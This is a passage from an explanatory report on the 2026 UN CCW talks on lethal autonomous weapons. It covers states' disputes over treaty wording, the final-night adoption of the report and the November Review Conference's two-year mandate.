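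Legal reviews survived, though states disagreed about how binding they are. Türkiye, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it accepted "must" only on the understanding that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations. Ukraine observed that some states outside the protocol review their weapons well, while some parties to it have no review procedure, which shows that a legal requirement alone does not ensure that states check their weapons.

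Russia also wanted to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not", which it called a change of style. Norway agreed that the two phrases meant more or less the same, but it and several others wanted to keep "it is prohibited". They favour a two-tier approach, in which states ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. Türkiye's statement on the last day lists the paragraphs on prohibited weapons among those worded with "must", which suggests that Russia's change was accepted.

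### The final night and the November conference

On the evening of Friday 4 September, In den Bosch suspended the formal meeting and asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a conference finish after its deadline. The report is therefore officially dated that Friday, although the meeting ended early on Saturday. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed and that the text was not yet public.

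Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" and named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes, but still judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria took a similar view at the preparatory committee the following week, complaining that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute but valuing the agreement on core elements after ten years of discussion.

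One practical reason to accept a weaker text was that any government could have blocked the report, leaving delegates with nothing to pass on after three years. Norway called the draft of 3 September a "razor-thin landing zone" and said it would need debugging later. The report recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

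Governments disagreed mainly about whether to negotiate next or hold more discussions. Shortly before the last session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. By the end of the session, 70 of the 128 parties were ready, along with six states outside the convention. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing, because the same disputes had returned in the last week. It also feared that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding treaty in 2027.

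Russia also wanted a new mandate, but wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, and the UK asked for one that preserved the consensus.

The Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 and gave the group two more years to work on an instrument, Anews reported, without deciding its legal nature. Supporters of a treaty got a task that goes beyond general discussion, though the work could still end in guidelines, an outcome opponents wanted to keep possible. Neither side had to change its position on what human control requires.

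The group can also reopen the question of predictability, because the elements don't bind its later work. "Adequately predictable" would meet Türkiye's objection, and Pakistan has said it could accept a qualifier. Britain has explained traceability as keeping enough data to reconstruct what the system did and why, a definition engineers would recognise. Russia has said it is willing to work on definitions. The United States and Israel would still have to agree, and they may want something in return because either can block a consensus.
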